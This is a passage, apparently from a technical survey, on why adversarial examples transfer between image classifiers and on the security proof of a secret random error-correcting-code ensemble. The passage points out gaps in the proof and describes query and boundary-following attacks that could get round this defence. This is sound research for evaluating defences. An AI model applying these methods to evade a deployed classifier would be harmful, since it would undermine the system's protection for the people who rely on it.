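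*Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those computed on ordinary ones, in line with Zhao and colleagues' results against defended targets. Shared fragile features do not easily explain this, because adversarial training discourages networks from using them. The paper used maps of which pixels influence a network's output and concluded that adversarially trained networks concentrate on the same meaningful parts of an image. Shared features may therefore explain transfer here too, but they need not be fragile ones that people cannot see.

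Adversarial examples can also transfer between models with different internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but represent inputs differently. Every perturbation of the input transfers between them because their outputs are identical. A perturbation applied to the internal representation usually doesn't transfer unless the two representations are geometrically aligned.

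### Bounds from gradients and smoothness

*TRS* (Yang et al., 2021) bounds the probability of transfer using two measurable properties. One is S, the cosine similarity between the models' loss gradients at the same input, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other is smoothness. A model is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, so a small β means the loss is nearly linear.

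Let G be the substitute and F the target. A transfer counts only if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. If neither model's gradient is ever longer than B, then

Pr[transfer] ≤ (ξ_G + ξ_F) / ( ℓ_min − c·B·(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − β·c² )

as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_G and ξ_F are the models' average losses on clean data, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model gives to a wrong label on any clean image, and S_max is the highest gradient similarity at any input. The square root reflects the attacker's difficulty in following two gradients at once. If they are at right angles, the best compromise lies at 45° to both and keeps 71% of the effect on each.

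Suppose both average losses are 0.05, ℓ_min is 3, c is 0.5 and B is 2. With β = 1, the bound is 13.3% if the gradients always point the same way and 9.6% if they are always at right angles. With β = 4 and the gradients still at right angles, the bound is 34%. In this example, losing smoothness raises the bound far more than dissimilar gradients lower it.

Yang and colleagues also give a lower bound. For an attack that aims at a chosen label t and fails on the substitute with probability at most τ, it is

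Pr[transfer] ≥ (1 − τ) − (η_G + η_F) − (c(1 + τ) + k_G(1 − τ)) / (k_F + c) − (c(1 − τ) / (k_F + c)) · √(2 − 2·S_min)

where η_G and η_F are the standard test errors and S_min is the lowest gradient similarity. To get k for either model, take the lowest loss for any label on the perturbed image and subtract the loss for t on the clean image. For the substitute, add βc²/2, divide by the length of the gradient of the loss for t, and take the largest value over all inputs. For the target, subtract βc²/2 instead and take the smallest value.

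Greater similarity raises this bound and a larger β lowers it, but its numerical value is of little use. Assuming k_F + c is positive, the right-hand side can exceed zero only if k_F is greater than k_G. If the two models are identical, k_F cannot be greater, because it is the minimum of a quantity whose maximum gives k_G. The bound therefore gives no guarantee of transfer between a model and its exact copy, even though every successful perturbation transfers between them.

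The upper bound helps explain why low gradient similarity alone gives little protection. A gradient describes the loss at a single point, so if the loss curves sharply, two models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere even though their decision boundaries are close together.

To test this, Yang and colleagues trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 with a penalty for similar gradients. With that penalty alone, a repeated-step attack at a per-pixel radius of 0.01 reduced accuracy to 0.0%. When they also penalised large gradients near each image, accuracy under the same attack was 50.5%. This is only indirect evidence about transfer, because the attacker could see the whole ensemble and the second penalty probably makes each member harder to fool on its own. They also measured transfer directly in an ensemble trained with an earlier method that penalises only gradient similarity, and perturbations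 still transferred easily between its members.

*FlyHack* (2026), which compares models of the fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks, reports a similar mismatch. Convolutional networks of the same size had an average gradient similarity of −0.08, yet half of the perturbations transferred between them, though this rate is based on only 24 outcomes. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticises the use of cosine similarity to compare gradients, because it treats all pixels as active even though adversarially trained networks largely ignore many of them. The paper instead measures which pixels an attacker can exploit.

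The original bounds also use the same β and B for both models. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) gives each model its own values, which is more realistic because a defender can change only the target model's values.

### Vulnerability and diversity

An attacker often doesn't know which model the target is. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat it as a random draw from a population of trained models. Let L(ρ) be the average loss of the whole population on the perturbed image. If ρ* is the perturbation that makes L largest, the transferability error of any other perturbation ρ is

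L(ρ*) − L(ρ)

For a squared loss, L(ρ) splits into two parts:

L(ρ) = (average output − y)² + variance of the outputs

Yao and colleagues call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity. Statisticians split prediction error into bias and variance in the same way.

Suppose each model outputs +1 or −1, and the perturbation fools a share p of them. The vulnerability is then 4p², the diversity is 4p(1 − p), and they add up to 4p. Diversity peaks when the perturbation fools half the models and falls to zero when it fools all of them, so a high diversity score does not indicate a good attack.

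Yao and colleagues take the split as a reason to choose substitutes that are both strong and diverse. But diversity in the formula means disagreement across the whole population about one perturbed image, and an attacker cannot simply raise that by picking more varied substitutes. A second theorem supports the advice better, because it gives an upper limit on the transferability error that shrinks roughly as 1/√T for T substitutes and grows with the statistical dependence between them. The proof allows the substitutes to be dependent, which is realistic because attackers usually train them for similar tasks.

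Yao and colleagues trained 54 small networks on each of three datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The networks covered every combination of six architectures, three ways of transforming the training images and three strengths of weight decay, which penalises large weights. The target was a separately trained ResNet-18. During a 20-step momentum attack, the success rate and the loss rose together, while the variance was about a tenth of the loss. Adding substitutes, up to 18 in one attack, also raised the success rate. On CIFAR-10, the diversity sometimes fell as they added models, but it made little difference because it was about 100 times smaller than the vulnerability.

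In these tests, vulnerability accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The theorem assumes that the substitutes and target come from the same population. The target was not one of the six architectures, so the result suggests that the approach can work even when this assumption doesn't hold exactly.

### Predictions for randomly regrouped classes

Shi and colleagues' defence uses binary classifiers trained after a coin toss has assigned each class to +1 or −1. An attacker might perturb an image of class y towards class t when the two classes have opposite signs.

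If nearby boundaries cause transfer, the outcome depends on the radius. A simple linear model shows why. Suppose there are N classes whose average images all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A coin toss gives each class a positive or negative sign. The classifier multiplies the image's similarity to each class average by that class's sign, adds the results, and returns the sign of the total. If class y is positive and class t is negative, the average image of class y scores +1, and moving it a fraction q of the way to the average image of class t changes the score to 1 − 2q, whatever the other classes' signs. Any move past halfway, a distance of about 0.71, therefore flips the output of every classifier with these two signs.

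An attacker who knows the coin tosses can flip a classifier with a perturbation of length just over 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 classes. But no single perturbation shorter than 0.71 can flip more than half of the classifiers, because any push towards the other classes is as likely to help the attacker as to hinder them. Between these two lengths, regrouping protects well against an attacker who doesn't know the coin tosses, even though every classifier is fragile. Real networks are not linear and real classes overlap, so this range may be much narrower or absent in practice.

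On the shared-feature account, how well attacks transfer depends on how a network solves the regrouped task. If it learns to recognise cats and assign them to whichever side the coin chose, it can use the same fragile cat features as an ordinary classifier, and attacks should still transfer. Shi and colleagues saw signs of this with frogs. If the network instead learns patterns that cats happen to share with the other classes on their side, its features depend on the coin tosses and transfer should fall. A version of the relabelling experiment could help distinguish these cases. Researchers would perturb images with an ordinary network, regroup the new labels by coin toss, train a binary classifier on the perturbed images and test it on clean ones. High accuracy would show that the regrouped task can be solved with the ordinary network's fragile features.

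Yang and colleagues' bounds don't guarantee that regrouping will help. Regrouping may make gradients less similar, but it doesn't limit β or B. If the regrouped task is harder to learn, the average loss also rises, which weakens the upper bound further.

According to Yao and colleagues' theory, an attacker should do better with many random binary classifiers than with an ordinary ten-class network, which does not come from the same population as the target. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) supports the general point, finding that transfer between detectors of faked images depended heavily on how the models were related, including whether they shared an architecture, pretraining or training data. An attack from an ordinary network could therefore fail only because the attacker chose the wrong substitute. The theory does not predict what share of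 random binary classifiers the best perturbation would flip, so that has to be measured.

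## An ensemble with a secret random code

If the best available perturbation flips half of the random binary classifiers that put an image's class and some wrong class on opposite sides, one such classifier is a poor defence. Shi and colleagues combine many, so that the attacker has to flip nearly all the classifiers that separate the two classes. The method they adapted was developed in the 1990s to improve accuracy, not security.

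### Codes that correct classifiers' mistakes

In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri showed how to sort inputs into many classes using only binary classifiers. They give each class a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s, and train one classifier for each position. The classifier for position 3, for example, learns to tell the classes with a 1 in that position from the classes with a 0. To label a new input, they run every classifier, write the output bits as a string, and return the class whose codeword is nearest in Hamming distance, the number of positions where two strings differ.

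If every pair of codewords differs in at least d positions, the nearest codeword is still correct after up to (d − 1)/2 mistakes, rounded down. One of the paper's codes for the ten digits has 15 positions and d = 7, so any three classifiers can be wrong without affecting the answer. A more common design uses one classifier per class ("is this a 4 or not?"). Its codewords differ in only two positions, so it cannot correct any mistakes.

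Dietterich and Bakiri tested longer codes with decision trees on eight datasets, and the codes did significantly better than an ordinary multiclass tree on six. In predicting how each letter of an English word is pronounced, they raised accuracy from 70.0% to 74.3%.

A code helps only if the classifiers make different mistakes. Two classifiers that learn the same split of the classes tend to fail on the same inputs, even if the labels are swapped in one of them. Dietterich and Bakiri therefore looked for codes in which both the codewords and the splits differ. They wrote that the key open problem was why the classifiers' errors were fairly independent even though all the classifiers learn from the same data with the same algorithm. They also noted that random codes are quite good on average, since two random strings of length M differ in about M/2 positions.

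Other researchers later used such codes against adversarial examples without keeping the code secret. According to *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (2020), one of these defences reduced the success rate of a standard white-box attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 29%. But *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reports that projected gradient descent with a loss function designed for this defence significantly reduced its robustness.

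### Making the code random and secret

Shi and colleagues made two changes. They choose the code by tossing coins and keep the result secret, and they let the ensemble abstain. To build an ensemble of M classifiers for N classes, the defender does the following:

1. Toss a fair coin for each class and each position, and record the results as +1 or −1 in a table Z with N rows and M columns. Row y is the codeword of class y.
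2. For each column, relabel every training image with the sign of its class in that column, and train a binary classifier on the relabelled images.

To classify an input x, the server then does this:

1. Run x through all M classifiers and collect their outputs in a string C(x).
2. Find the codeword nearest to C(x), and let d* be its distance.
3. Return that codeword's class if d* < M·r, and otherwise return ω.

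The threshold r is a fraction that the defender chooses, and the construction requires it to be below 1/3.

Dietterich and Bakiri also considered letting a classifier decline to answer, as when a machine that reads postal codes should pass an envelope to a person. They measured confidence by how much closer a string is to the nearest codeword than to the second nearest. Shi and colleagues use only the distance to the nearest codeword, so a string far from every codeword gets no label even if one is clearly closer than the rest.

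With ten classes and 100 columns, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, far too many to guess. There are far fewer different classifiers, because ten classes can be split into two groups in only 512 ways, including the useless split that puts all ten on the same side. Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, trained a simple classifier for each of the 512 splits so that they could assemble any code. An attacker with enough computing power could do the same with neural networks. The security bound allows for this, because it depends on how well a perturbation works on average over all the splits.

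### A four-class example

The table shows a code with four classes and ten columns. The last two rows are the outputs of the ten classifiers for an image of a cat, before and after an attacker perturbs it to look like a dog. With r = 0.2, the ensemble returns a label only if fewer than two outputs disagree with a codeword.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
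| Cat | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | + | − |
| Dog | − | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | − | − |
| Frog | + | + | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |
| Truck | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | − | + | + |
| Output, clean cat | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| Output, perturbed cat | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | + | + | − |

On the clean image, only classifier 8 is wrong. The string is at distance 1 from the cat codeword and at least 4 from the others, so the ensemble returns "cat".

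Cat and dog have opposite signs in columns 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9. The perturbation flips classifiers 4 and 5, which leaves the string at distance 3 from cat and 2 from dog. Neither distance is below the threshold, so the ensemble abstains. If the perturbation also flipped classifier 1 or 9, the distance to dog would fall to 1 and the attack would succeed.

The attacker does not need to change the outputs in the other five columns. Cat and dog have the same sign there, so an output that is right for the cat also matches the dog codeword. The attacker also benefits from column 8, where the classifier mistakenly returned the dog's sign before the attack.

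Four classes allow only seven useful splits, so some of the ten columns must repeat a split. Columns 1 and 4 are identical, and column 7 is column 2 with the signs swapped.

### The bound for a fixed perturbation

Take an image x of class y and a perturbation ρ, both fixed before the defender tosses any coins, and pick one wrong class t. For the ensemble to return t, its output string must disagree with t's codeword in fewer than M·r positions. Each column falls into one of two cases:

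- With probability 1/2, y and t have the same sign. The output matches t's codeword if it has that sign, which happens with probability at most 1.
- With probability 1/2, y and t have opposite signs. The attacker then needs the perturbation to flip the classifier.

The failure rate δ is the probability that the perturbation does not flip a random binary classifier, counting only those that give y and t opposite signs. If it is at least δ, a flip happens with probability at most 1 − δ. Putting the two cases together:

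Pr[output matches t's codeword] ≤ ½ · 1 + ½ · (1 − δ) = 1 − δ/2

Each output therefore disagrees with t's codeword with probability at least δ/2, so the expected number of disagreements over the whole string is at least M·δ/2. The attacker needs fewer than M·r. If r is below δ/2, the number of disagreements must fall below its expected value for the attack to succeed, and a shortfall that large becomes less likely as the number of columns grows.

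Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit on that luck. Suppose M independent events each happen with probability at least p. The probability that no more than M·(p − a) of them happen is then at most exp(−2Ma²), for any positive a. Here the events are disagreements, so p = δ/2 and a = δ/2 − r:

Pr[ensemble returns t] ≤ exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² ) if r < δ/2

An attack succeeds if the ensemble returns any of the N − 1 wrong classes. If the failure rate is at least δ for each of them, adding up the probabilities gives

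Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ (N − 1) · exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² )

The condition r < δ/2 is easy to overlook because the formula squares the difference between r and δ/2, which removes its sign. A perturbation that flips every classifier separating y from t has δ = 0 and can succeed every time, but for M = 100, r = 0.1 and a single wrong class, the formula would still give 0.14.

The argument also requires the columns to be independent. For one fixed image and one fixed perturbation, they are independent because each column is a fresh random split, chosen by coin tosses, and the defender trains each classifier separately. This also settles the question that Dietterich and Bakiri left open, but only for a single image at a time. The full proof needs a separate step for attackers who have seen the ensemble's answers.

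### A worked example

Take N = 10 classes, M = 100 classifiers, r = 0.1 and δ = 0.5. The attacker expects 25 disagreements with the target's codeword and needs nine or fewer. The bound for one wrong class is

exp( −2 · 100 · (0.25 − 0.1)² ) = exp(−4.5) ≈ 0.011

and for all nine it is about 0.10. With 300 classifiers, the bound for all nine falls to about 0.00001. A perturbation that flips half of the separating classifiers therefore almost never fools the ensemble.

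If the perturbation flips 80% of them, δ is 0.2 and δ/2 equals r. The bound is then 1 for each wrong class, which makes it vacuous. More classifiers wouldn't help, since the exponent is zero for any M. Experiments are needed to determine whether real perturbations leave δ well above 2r.

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but loose. The number of disagreements follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a biased coin, so the probability can be calculated directly. If each output disagrees with probability 0.25, the probability of nine or fewer disagreements is 0.00004, about 250 times smaller than the Hoeffding bound of 0.011. For δ = 0.2, the direct calculation gives 45%, so the weakness in that case is not caused by the loose bound.

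The closer δ gets to 2r, the more classifiers the defender needs. The table shows how many it takes to bring the Hoeffding bound for all nine wrong classes down to 1%, with r = 0.1.

| Failure rate δ | Classifiers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 150 |
| 0.4 | about 340 |
| 0.3 | about 1,360 |
| 0.22 | about 34,000 |

The defender has to train each of them as a separate network and run it on every query. Shi and colleagues used far fewer in their experiments. Shi's thesis gives M = 128 for MNIST and M = 32 for CIFAR-10. With 32 classifiers, r = 1/8 and δ = 0.5, the Hoeffding bound for nine wrong classes is above 1, and the direct binomial calculation gives 0.23. An ensemble of that size can still do well in tests, but the theorem gives only a weak guarantee for it.

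### Two gaps in the published bound

Shi and colleagues include the factor N − 1 in their proof but leave it out of the final bound. The published formula would therefore give 0.011 in the example instead of 0.10. This makes little difference when M is large, because the exponential soon outweighs a factor of nine.

The factor may also matter less than it seems, because a perturbation usually resembles only one wrong class. Suppose ρ makes a cat look like a dog and flips half of the classifiers that separate cats from dogs, but none of the others. Only half of the classifiers that separate cats from frogs also separate cats from dogs, so ρ flips a quarter of the classifiers that separate cats from frogs, and the failure rate for frogs is 0.75. The Hoeffding bound for frogs is then below one in a million. The total over all nine wrong classes stays close to 0.011, nearly all of it from dogs.

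The second gap concerns classifiers that are already wrong on the clean image, like number 8 in the table. The definition of δ counts a classifier as a failure for the attacker if its output does not change. But if it already returned the target's sign, no change is exactly what the attacker wants. If a share e of the classifiers that separate y from t are wrong on the clean image, the bound for one output becomes

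Pr[output matches t's codeword] ≤ 1 − δ/2 + e/2

With e = 5%, the disagreement rate in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.225, and the bound for all nine wrong classes rises from 0.10 to 0.40. With 300 classifiers, the bound is still only about 0.0008. The security challenge requires the ensemble to label the clean image correctly, but individual classifiers in it may be wrong. Redefining δ as the share of separating classifiers that do not return the target's sign on the perturbed image would also close the gap, because the original bound would then hold without the extra term.

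### The cost in abstentions

The threshold that stops attackers can also make the ensemble abstain on honest users' images. Suppose each classifier has a 5% chance of misclassifying an honest user's image. An ensemble of 100 makes five mistakes on average and abstains if there are ten or more, which happens about 2.8% of the time. With 300 classifiers, it abstains at 30 or more mistakes, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Longer codes therefore help both honest users and the defender, as long as r is above the error rate on clean images and below δ/2.

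For a fixed number of classifiers, the defender must trade one off against the other. The table uses M = 100, δ = 0.5 and a 5% error rate, and its last two columns cover all nine wrong classes.

| r | Abstentions on clean images | Hoeffding bound on attacks | Direct binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56% | 0.003 | 0.0000002 |
| 0.10 | 2.8% | 0.10 | 0.0004 |
| 0.15 | 0.01% | none (above 1) | 0.05 |
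| 0.20 | almost none | none (above 1) | 0.90 |

At r = 0.15 the ensemble almost never abstains unnecessarily, and direct calculation still bounds the attacker's success at 5%, even though Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee. A defender who relied on Hoeffding's inequality would choose a stricter threshold than necessary.

Attackers can also cause abstentions on purpose. In the example, a perturbation that flips half of the separating classifiers changes about 25 of the 100 outputs. This moves the string away from the right codeword and towards the wrong one, and the ensemble almost always returns ω. If all the outputs were right to begin with, ten flips would force an abstention, whereas getting the wrong label would take at least 41 flips among the roughly 50 classifiers that separate the two classes. The bound therefore limits wrong labels but does not guarantee right ones. An attacker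 who only wants to stop a service from recognising an image has a much easier task.

### Why the error on each image matters

Shi advises setting r above the standard test error of the binary classifiers, because the ensemble would otherwise abstain on too many legitimate images. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the test error is an average over images, whereas the ensemble decides whether to abstain on each image separately.

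In the calculation above, every image had the same 5% error rate. Suppose instead that the classifiers are wrong 1% of the time on four-fifths of the images and 21% of the time on the rest, so the average is still 5%. With r = 0.1 and M = 100, the ensemble labels nearly all the easy images and abstains on 99.9% of the hard ones, which raises the overall abstention rate from 2.8% to about 20%. Adding classifiers doesn't help, because as M grows, the share of wrong outputs on each image approaches that image's error rate, and the ensemble ends up abstaining on every image whose rate is above r.

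Such images can arise naturally. For example, half of the classifiers might treat a blurred photograph of a cat as a cat and half as a dog. Only half of the classifiers separate cats from dogs, and half of those are wrong, so 25% of all the classifiers are wrong on this photograph. The outputs follow the same pattern as in the attack with δ = 0.5, and the ensemble abstains just as reliably. If nearly all the classifiers treat the cat as a dog, the output string is close to the dog codeword, and the ensemble returns "dog" even without an attack.

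Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit for codes without secrecy or abstention. In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, they compare the error of a coded classifier with that of the best possible one. They prove, under some conditions, that the extra error falls exponentially as the distance between codewords grows if the classifiers' errors are independent. But if part of the error is specific to a class and affects every classifier in the same way, some extra error remains however long the code is.

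They also trained classifiers on features of real photographs. With 12 classes from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the extra error fell from 5.1 percentage points when the closest codewords differed in one position to about 0.1 points when they differed in about 85. Most of the improvement came before the distance reached 36. In another test, a code with at least 2.5 times the distance between codewords did slightly worse than a shorter one. Kumoi and colleagues explain that the average error depends mainly on inputs close to the boundary between classes, where errors fall most slowly.

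The coin tosses also affect how hard the binary tasks are. Dietterich and Bakiri tried five random ways of matching codewords to classes and found no significant difference in accuracy. Evron and colleagues tried all 3.6 million ways of matching ten codewords to the ten digits. Using linear classifiers and a random code of only eight columns, they found that accuracy ranged from about 77% to 88.5%. The best results came from giving similar codewords to similar classes, which makes the splits easier to learn.

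A defender could use this to reduce errors on clean images, but it would make the ensemble less secure. Cats and dogs would have similar codewords, so fewer classifiers would separate them and an attacker would have fewer to flip. The columns would also no longer come from independent fair coin tosses, which the factor of ½ in the bound depends on.

Raising the threshold would also weaken the bound for every image, because the same r applies to all of them. To label most of the hard images in the example, the defender would need r above 0.21. At r = 0.22, the Hoeffding bound is uninformative unless δ is above 0.44. With δ = 0.5, the defender would need about 3,800 classifiers, instead of about 150, to bring the bound down to 1%.

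## What query answers reveal about the code

The bound for a fixed perturbation ρ does not cover an attacker who first sends the ensemble some images and then chooses ρ based on the labels it returns, because ρ may then depend on the code. Theorem 4, the main theorem of Shi and colleagues, is meant to extend the guarantee to a single batch of queries.

### Theorem 4

The theorem concerns an attacker who sends Q nonadaptive queries, reads all the answers and then returns one perturbation for a given image x. Suppose the attacker gets a wrong label out of the ensemble with probability greater than ε, where r is below 1/3 and M·r is a whole number. Then some algorithm can find a perturbation for a single random binary classifier, without querying it, whose failure rate satisfies

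δ < 2 · ( r + √( ln(1/ε) / (2M) ) )

The algorithm succeeds with probability at least

1 − 4NQ · √( M(1 − r) / (2πr) ) · 0.945ᴹ

where 0.945 stands for 3 divided by 2 to the power 5/3.

The first formula is the fixed-perturbation bound solved for δ. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, an attack that works half the time implies a failure rate below 0.32, so its perturbation flips more than 68% of the classifiers that separate the two classes. If no perturbation flips that many, no such attack exists. The limit on the failure rate falls to 0.24 with 1,000 classifiers and approaches 2r as M grows. Like the bound it comes from, the formula lacks the factor N − 1. Restoring it raises the limit for 100 classifiers from 0.32 to 0.44.

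The second formula covers the risk that query answers reveal something about the code. For ten classes, 100 classifiers, r = 0.1 and 800 queries, it gives about −1,300, which guarantees nothing. The defender would need about 320 classifiers to raise it to 99%. Most of this weakness arises because the proof replaces a term that depends on r with its worst value, at r = 1/3. Shi's thesis keeps the dependence on r, which changes 0.945ᴹ to about 0.69ᴹ at r = 0.1, but it omits a factor of M that the argument needs. With that factor restored, the chance of failure for 100 classifiers and 800 queries is only about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

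### How the reduction works

Let f₁ be the random classifier that the algorithm has to fool. As in the toy example with 50 classifiers, the algorithm trains the other M − 1 members itself, runs the attack on the ensemble and uses the resulting perturbation against f₁. But now the attack also sends Q queries. The algorithm may not query f₁, so it answers the attack's queries using only the M − 1 classifiers it trained.

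If f₁'s vote would not have changed any of the answers, the attack returns the same perturbation ρ as it would against the full ensemble. That ρ fools the full ensemble with probability above ε, but it may not fool f₁, because the attack could overfit to the classifiers that produced the answers and fail on a new one.

To rule out overfitting, Shi and colleagues repeat the argument for each classifier. If the answers do not depend on classifier j, then neither does ρ, so ρ is no better suited to classifier j than to a fresh one. They conclude that the M flips are independent and equally likely, and apply the fixed-perturbation bound.

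### The leakage lemma

All of this depends on a lemma about a single query q and a single classifier j. The lemma gives an upper bound on the probability, over the coin tosses for all the other classifiers, that j's vote affects the ensemble's answer.

Without classifier j, there are M − 1 votes. The missing vote can affect the output only if these votes are at the threshold distance from some codeword, so that one more disagreement turns a label into ω. The number of strings of length M − 1 at distance exactly M·r from a given codeword is the binomial coefficient C(M − 1, M·r). The proof doubles this number to cover both sides of the threshold and multiplies it by N, the number of codewords.

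It then needs the probability of each string, which it gets by symmetry. Shi and colleagues assume that swapping the labels +1 and −1 in the training data simply swaps the classifier's outputs. A column of coin tosses is exactly as likely as the same column with every sign reversed, so a random binary classifier returns +1 on q with probability exactly 1/2, whatever q is. The votes are independent, so each string of M − 1 votes has probability 1/2ᴹ⁻¹. This gives

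Pr[vote j matters] ≤ 2N · C(M − 1, M·r) / 2ᴹ⁻¹

For N = 10, M = 100 and r = 0.1, the result is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Shi's thesis has the same formula but leaves out the symmetry argument.

### Where the lemma breaks down

Neither the paper nor the thesis includes the check that follows. The count is correct for a codeword independent of the votes, but the codewords and the votes come from the same coin tosses.

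The symmetry argument establishes that the votes are uniform, but the counting step also requires them to be independent of the codewords, and for any recognisable image they aren't. For example, the votes on a clear picture of a cat form a uniformly random string, and so does the cat codeword, but the two strings differ in about 5% of positions instead of the 50% expected if they were independent.

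If the classifiers' outputs were independent random bits, the ensemble would be useless because it would return ω for practically every image. With 100 classifiers and ten unrelated codewords, the probability that a random string differs from at least one codeword in at most nine positions is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The true probability is easy to work out for a query whose votes disagree with its own class's codeword at some rate e, independently of one another. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, the ensemble returns the label if there are at most nine disagreements. The answer therefore hangs on the last vote when exactly nine of the other 99 disagree, which has probability

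C(99, 9) · e⁹ · (1 − e)⁹⁰

| Disagreement rate e | Probability that the answer hangs on a given vote |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00014 |
| 5% (a clean image in the earlier examples) | 0.033 |
| 10% (equal to r) | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.00004 |
| 50% (as the lemma assumes) | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

If an attacker sends 800 clean images, any given classifier's vote decides about 27 of the answers, but the proof requires that it decide none.

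Adding more classifiers solves this for clean images. At a 5% error rate, the probability drops below one in a billion by M = 1,000. But the attacker chooses the queries, and can search for images at the threshold without using any. With only a set of its own random classifiers, the attacker can estimate how often the votes on an image will disagree with its class, then perturb the image, or blend it with another, until that rate is close to r. For such images, the probability falls only in proportion to 1/√M. It is still about 4% with 1,000 classifiers and 1.3% with 10,000.

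This is a gap in the proof, not an attack. When an answer depends on one vote, the attacker can't tell which classifier cast it, and turning many such answers into a good perturbation could be hard. A result close to the theorem may still be true. There appears to be no published correction of the theorem or reply to it, and the thesis repeats the lemma with the same flaw.

### A weaker bound that avoids the lemma

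A different argument, also not in the published work, uses only the number of possible sets of answers and involves no claim about what the answers reveal.

Each query has N + 1 possible answers: the N labels and ω. Q queries can therefore produce at most (N + 1)^Q different transcripts, a transcript being the full list of answers. An attacker with a fixed strategy returns one perturbation for each transcript, so there is a list of at most (N + 1)^Q perturbations that the strategy could ever return, and that list exists before the defender tosses a coin. The attack can succeed only if something on the list fools the ensemble. If every perturbation in P has a failure rate of at least δ, and δ/2 is above r, adding up the fixed-perturbation bounds gives

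Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ (N + 1)^Q · (N − 1) · exp( −2M(δ/2 − r)² )

The bound also holds when the attacker chooses queries adaptively. Each query of a deterministic attacker depends only on the earlier answers, so the transcript still determines everything the attacker does. A randomised attacker chooses at random among deterministic strategies, none of which beats the bound.

With ten classes, every query multiplies the bound by 11. At δ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the defender needs ln 11 / (2 · 0.15²), or about 53, more classifiers to offset each query. An attack with 800 queries, like those on Amazon's and Google's digit classifiers, would require about 42,600 classifiers in addition to the 150 or so needed against an attacker who sends none. An ensemble of 300 has a guarantee against four queries, but with a fifth the bound exceeds 1. At δ = 0.3, the defender needs 480 more classifiers per query.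 These figures use Hoeffding's inequality; the sharper Chernoff bound reduces the number per query at δ = 0.5 from 53 to 33.

Part of the theorem's asymptotic conclusion still holds. Shi and colleagues conclude that, if their assumption holds, no attacker can succeed with a polynomial number of nonadaptive queries, meaning a number that grows no faster than some fixed power of N. The counting bound supports a similar statement, even for adaptive queries, but the defender must know the number of queries in advance and enlarge the ensemble to match. In the original theorem, a single polynomial-sized ensemble would have withstood any polynomial number of queries.

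The count is pessimistic, because most transcripts almost never occur. If the attacker sends only clean images, the ensemble nearly always returns the right label, which the attacker already knew. Suppose the attacker sends 800 clean images, each with a 5% error rate. With 500 classifiers, the chance that any of the 800 answers differs from the right label is about 0.3%. If none differs, the attacker returns the same perturbation as without queries, so the answers can add at most 0.3 percentage points to the success rate. The attacker learns only from answers it cannot predict, and those come from images near the threshold.

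Beyond a certain point, further queries do not increase the number of classifiers the defender needs. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 brightness values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attacker may change each by at most 8, there are at most 17³⁰⁷² possible perturbations. After about 3,630 queries, the number of transcripts exceeds that figure, and the bound can use the number of perturbations instead. At δ = 0.5, about 194,000 classifiers would be enough for any number of queries. They would be enough even against an attacker who knows the whole code, because with high probability no allowed perturbation of x would fool the ensemble. This is a strong assumption about δ, which has to hold for every perturbation in P, including ones that no known attack would find.

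*Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a related lower bound, for classifiers in general, on the number of queries an attacker needs. The attacker knows neither the training sample nor the random choices made in training, and tries to find a perturbation that pushes many inputs into regions the classifier misclassifies. The bound depends on how unpredictable those regions are, as measured by a geometric version of entropy. In Shi and colleagues' model, the attacker already has the training data, so the unpredictability has to come from the code.

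### Attacks that follow the boundary

Decision-based attacks, which follow the boundary between classes, need no substitute model. As Shi describes them, the attacker starts from any image that already gets a wrong label and tries small random changes, keeping those that bring it closer to x without losing the wrong label. To attack the secret ensemble, an attacker could start from a real photograph of a dog and move it towards the cat, rejecting any step that changes the answer from "dog". The attack succeeds if the image gets within the radius of the cat.

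Unlike Theorem 4, the counting bound covers these attacks. But it would take about 53,000 classifiers to withstand 1,000 queries, the number NIST says is typically enough for an attack.

Abstention may hide less from such an attacker than it seems to. At the edge of the region where the ensemble returns "dog", the votes are one disagreement short of the threshold. An image normally crosses the edge because one classifier flips, since two are unlikely to flip at exactly the same point. Close to that point, the edge is therefore the boundary of a single member. An attacker who measures which way the edge is tilted learns in which direction that member flips most easily, even though the ensemble was supposed to hide the outputs of individual members. The attacker still doesn't know which member it is, and the next stretch of the edge may belong to another.

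Measuring the boundary's tilt takes many queries. One method is to move slightly off the boundary, then search along each pixel value separately for the point where the label changes back. At ten queries per search, one measurement on a CIFAR-10 image takes about 30,000 queries. Attackers can use measurements like this to recover an ordinary network.

### Recovering a network from its labels

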